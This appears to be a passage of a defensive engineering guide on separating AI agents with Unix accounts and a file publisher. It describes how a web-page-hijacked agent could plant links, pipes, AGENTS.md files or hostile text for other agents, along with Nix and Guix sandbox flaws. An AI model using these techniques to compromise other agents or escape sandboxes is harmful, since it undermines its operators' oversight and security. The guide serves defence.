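| Directory | Owner | Group | Mode | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/team` and its immediate subdirectories, except `staging` | root | root | 0755 | Stops agents from renaming or replacing the directories below |
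| `/srv/team/work/a` | A | A | 0700 | A's private working files |
| `/srv/team/tmp/a` | A | A | 0700 | A's private temporary files |
| `/srv/team/outbox/a` | A | publisher | 0750 | A writes, the publisher reads |
| `/srv/team/staging` | publisher | publisher | 0700 | Copies in progress |
| `/srv/team/published/a` | publisher | team | 0750 | The publisher writes, all agents read |

B and C have matching directories of their own.

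A simpler version leaves out the publisher and gives A's outbox mode 0755, so the other agents can read it but not write to it. B cannot delete or replace A's files, but A can still leave a link or pipe there for B to open. In the full layout, B and C cannot enter A's outbox, so they read the published copies instead.

The design resembles that of Nix, a package manager that has to build software from untrusted instructions. According to Nix's *Multi-User Mode*, builds run under special accounts, a privileged account owns the shared store of finished packages, and a background program, the daemon, makes all changes to the store.

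Each build also gets a private temporary directory. Nix's *Building* explains that Nix points four environment variables, including `TMPDIR`, to this directory so that the build does not accidentally write temporary files elsewhere. The directory's location also matters. GCVE's *GHSA-8vh4-gppm-m3jm* (2025) describes how Nix and two related package managers, Lix and Guix, put build directories where every user could write, which let other users trick them into using a directory that already had contents.

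Some programs ignore `TMPDIR` and use `/tmp` anyway, so the four `protected_` settings should stay on.

### The handoff

Suppose A has saved `findings.md` in its outbox and wants to pass it on.

1. A's harness asks the publisher to publish `findings.md`. The publisher accepts only a filename, not a path.
2. The publisher opens the file inside A's outbox, refusing links and using the non-waiting method described for pipes.
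3. It checks that it has opened a regular file that belongs to UID 1001 and is below the size limit.
4. It creates a new file in `staging` and copies the contents into it.
5. It computes a hash, a short code that identifies the contents, from the copy. It records the hash, the writer's UID, the original name and the time in a log that no agent can change.
6. It makes the copy read-only, with mode 0444, and moves it to `/srv/team/published/a` under a new name, such as `findings-7.md`. It never replaces an earlier version.

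The publisher has to copy the file because another process may still have the original open for writing. GNU Guix's *Fixed-Output Derivation Sandbox Bypass (CVE-2024-27297)* describes this flaw in Guix and Nix. A build could pass an open file descriptor to a process outside its sandbox, and that process could change the file after the daemon had checked its hash. Both projects fixed this by copying the output to a new file before storing it.

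In the layout above, A can still change its file while the publisher is copying it. But the hash is computed from the finished copy, which B and C both read, so A cannot show them different texts under the same name.

Nix's fix introduced a more serious flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39860 Detail*, Nix put the temporary copy in a directory the build controlled, where the build could plant a symbolic link. The daemon, which usually runs as root, followed the link and overwrote its target. By default, any user could submit builds and so gain root privileges. According to Nix's advisory, the flaw affected all default configurations of NixOS, the operating system built around Nix. The project released fixes in April 2026.

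The publisher avoids this mistake by making its copies in a directory that no agent can write to. It also runs under an ordinary account, so a similar bug would expose only the files that account can reach.

In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-64846* (2026) recorded another race involving links in Nix, which could cause Nix to erase the contents of files outside the sandbox. The race was low severity and affected only an experimental feature, but it is another reason to keep the publisher small and review it carefully.

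### What gets through

Suppose a web page has hijacked A.

| What A puts in its outbox | What the publisher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link to a private file | Refuses to open it | Stopped |
| Hard link to another account's file | Sees that A does not own the file | Stopped |
| Named pipe | Opens it without waiting and sees that it is not a regular file | Stopped |
| Archive that contains links or pipes | Publishes it | Needs a further rule |
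| `AGENTS.md` or a build script | Publishes it | Needs a further rule |
| Hostile text in `findings.md` | Publishes it | Needs a further rule |

When each agent has its own account, the publisher can check a file's owner, which is a better test for hard links than counting the file's names. A hard link has the same owner as the original file, so the publisher can reject a link to B's file without also rejecting A's own files that have two names. According to a comment in Lix's source code, without a similar check a build could contain a hard link to the system's password hashes, and the daemon would copy them into a file that everyone can read. This attack works only where the kernel's hard link rule is off.

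A owns its outbox, so a hijacked A could let B write files there. The ownership check also guards against this, because the publisher would refuse to publish B's files as A's.

The publisher can refuse archives, or B can unpack them with a tool that rejects links, pipes and paths outside the target directory.

To guard against planted `AGENTS.md` files and build scripts, B's harness and developer tools must not treat the published directory as a project. They should not load instructions, run hooks or start Git there. Publishing only a few data formats, such as plain text and tables, is safer than blocking known configuration file names.

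Hostile text in `findings.md` is harder to defend against because B's model has to read the findings to use them. A further rule therefore has to limit what B can do after reading them, as Zha and Wang's defence does. If A reads the open web, B's harness can treat everything A publishes as tainted.

### Supporting settings

Mounting attaches a file system to a directory. An administrator can also mount an existing directory at a second path (a bind mount) and give that path stricter options. The effects in the table are based on the command's manual page, *mount(8)*.

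| Option | Where to use it | What it adds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nosymfollow` | Outboxes and published files | The kernel follows no symbolic links there | Hard links, pipes |
| `nodev` | All agent directories | Device files have no effect | Pipes |
| `noexec` | Outboxes and published files | Nobody can run a program there directly | Scripts that an interpreter reads |
| `nosuid` | All agent directories | Programs cannot gain their owner's or group's rights | Programs that run with the user's own rights |
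| `ro` (read-only) | Published files, as the agents see them | Agents cannot write there even if the permissions are wrong | Writes through another path |

Unlike `protected_symlinks`, `nosymfollow` doesn't depend on who owns the link or whether the directory is sticky, so it helps even when agents share an account. It also covers links in the middle of a path. Linux has had it since version 5.10, according to Ubuntu's *mount(2)*.

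However, *mount(8)* notes that agents can still create links and that `realpath` still works. A file tool that resolves a link and then opens the destination therefore bypasses the option, so the tool still needs its own check.

The publisher needs a writable path to the files that agents see as read-only. That path should include both `staging` and `published` on the same mount, because Linux cannot move a file between mounts in a single step. Options on one mount do not automatically apply to file systems mounted beneath it. `findmnt` shows which options are in effect.

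Configuration should belong to root and stay outside the agents' directories. An agent that owns its working directory can replace an `AGENTS.md` file there, even if the file is read-only. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that only the user should edit agents' configuration files, by hand, and that agents should never be able to change them, even with the user's approval.

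Each agent also needs a disk quota, or it could fill the disk and stop the others from saving. The publisher should limit the size of each file and the number of files waiting, and take one request from each agent in turn so that no agent can delay the others by sending thousands. Any step that waits for an agent needs a time limit.

NVIDIA also recommends destroying and recreating sandboxes regularly, for example weekly for virtual machines. This removes old secrets and would also remove planted objects that no agent has opened yet.

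### Which advice has been tested?

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts with the `protected_` settings | Tested: Cook's 2018 trial of the pipe and file rules |
| Open one directory at a time and refuse links | Tested: Commey's scripted attacks on macOS |
| Restrict an agent after it reads tainted text | Tested: Zha and Wang's trial on one framework |
| Private temporary directories | Past flaws in Nix, Lix and Guix |
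| Copy the file, and do so where no agent can write | Past flaws in Nix and Guix |
| Read-only configuration | Demonstrated attacks and NVIDIA's experience |
| Ownership check, mount options, size and time limits | Reasoned from how Linux works |

None of the three tests used this layout. A team that adopts it should plant a harmless object of each type and confirm that the publisher rejects each one.

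### Designs that work this way

Several agent systems already combine private directories with controlled handoffs. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for mathematical research. Each sub-agent can write only to its own sandboxed directory and has limited permission to read others' work. Sub-agents exchange files instead of messages, and a central orchestrator must approve each file before another sub-agent receives it. File system permissions protect finished work, and the system can also check hashes.

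The orchestrator does not read the files it passes on, so the separate validation step would have to catch any hostile instructions in them. The design is mainly meant to stop one agent's reasoning errors from spreading to the others. Cao and colleagues report that the system solved 11 mathematical problems in two months, but they did not test it against attacks.

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies in which AI professionals give work to AI assistants. Each assistant works in a temporary container with a writable copy of its professional's home directory. Shared company documents are in `/mnt/company`, which is read-only and shows only what that professional may read. Other professionals' home directories are not mounted.

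When the assistant finishes, OfficeTown checks for changes to protected paths, invalid files and conflicts with newer versions before it saves anything. It also makes its own record of which files changed instead of relying on the assistant's report. Colleagues can see a document only after the professional has accepted and shared it. A hijacked assistant could still plant something in its own professional's home directory, and a later assistant would come across it there if the checks and the review missed it.

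OfficeTown's experiments measured the quality of the work, not resistance to attack. Wei and colleagues list the settings for one simulated company. Its security profile was called `legacy-dev`, its overall monitor recorded violations without stopping the run, and each assistant had a time limit of 1,200 seconds.

Osaurus, a Mac application for running agents, puts all agents in one virtual machine but gives each its own Linux account and home directory, according to its *Sandbox Internals*. Each agent also has a secret token that identifies it to the Mac. The token's file has mode 0600, so other agents cannot read it, and its directory has mode 0711, so they cannot list the files there. Osaurus rejects requests over 8 MiB and stops package installations after two or four minutes, depending on the package manager.

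Osaurus separates agents less strongly in two cases. Agents normally share the virtual machine's system software, and an agent with installation rights can add packages as root. An experimental setting, off by default, gives agents separate copies. On macOS 15, Osaurus runs agents without separate accounts or a virtual machine, and their commands can read the Mac's files. The documentation describes many protections but reports no test in which one agent attacked another.

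*Build a multi-agent supervisor pattern on Red Hat AI* (2026) avoids a shared directory by giving each agent a new sandbox that lasts only until the agent returns a text summary. In a demonstration with simulated data, the network rules blocked a forbidden connection, but Red Hat does not report testing the file isolation with an attack. This approach suits agents that return short results. It prevents links and pipes from passing between agents, but hostile text can still pass.

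### What the layout costs

The most obvious drawback is inconvenience. B can't correct a spelling mistake in A's published report, so it has to publish a new version or ask A to do so. Agents that edit the same code need separate copies of the repository and have to exchange changes as patches. If each version gets a new name, the agents also need a way to find the latest one.

Some builds will fail because the publisher rejects symbolic links and published programs lose their permission to run. Agents therefore cannot hand over a project folder that depends on symbolic links, such as one with packages installed by npm. It is usually better to publish the source code and a list of packages and let the next agent build the project in its own directory, where links and programs still work.

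Copies take up space. A 2 GB dataset uses 6 GB if A leaves the original in its outbox and B makes a working copy of the published version. Some file systems reduce this by letting copies share storage until one of them changes. Guix's developers warn that the extra copying may also slow down outputs with many files.

### When is one shared account enough?

The agents can reasonably share one account if they all handle equally trusted content and have the same rights and tools, because no agent is then an easier target than the others. An example is a team that works only on the user's own code, without web access or messages from outsiders. Red Hat recommends asking what an attacker could reach through one compromised agent. If the answer is the same for every agent, separate accounts add little protection.

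A shared account can also be deliberate. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, runs every agent under its user's own UID. The logs then show which person is responsible for each job, and no agent has rights that its user lacks. But jobs run under separate accounts can also be traced to a person if the system records which user each account belongs to.

People still need to be separated from each other. In the workshop described in *Agents for Everyone* (2026), each participant had a Unix account and could not see the others' work. The organisers chose Unix accounts partly because they were simpler than containers.

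Two accounts may be enough for a small team. One runs the agents that read web pages, emails or other people's code, and the other runs the agents that hold secrets or can publish. The publisher handles only files that pass from the first group to the second. This prevents the agents most exposed to attack from planting links or pipes for the agents that could do the most harm. Agents within each group can still share files freely. Nobody appears to have tested this compromise either.
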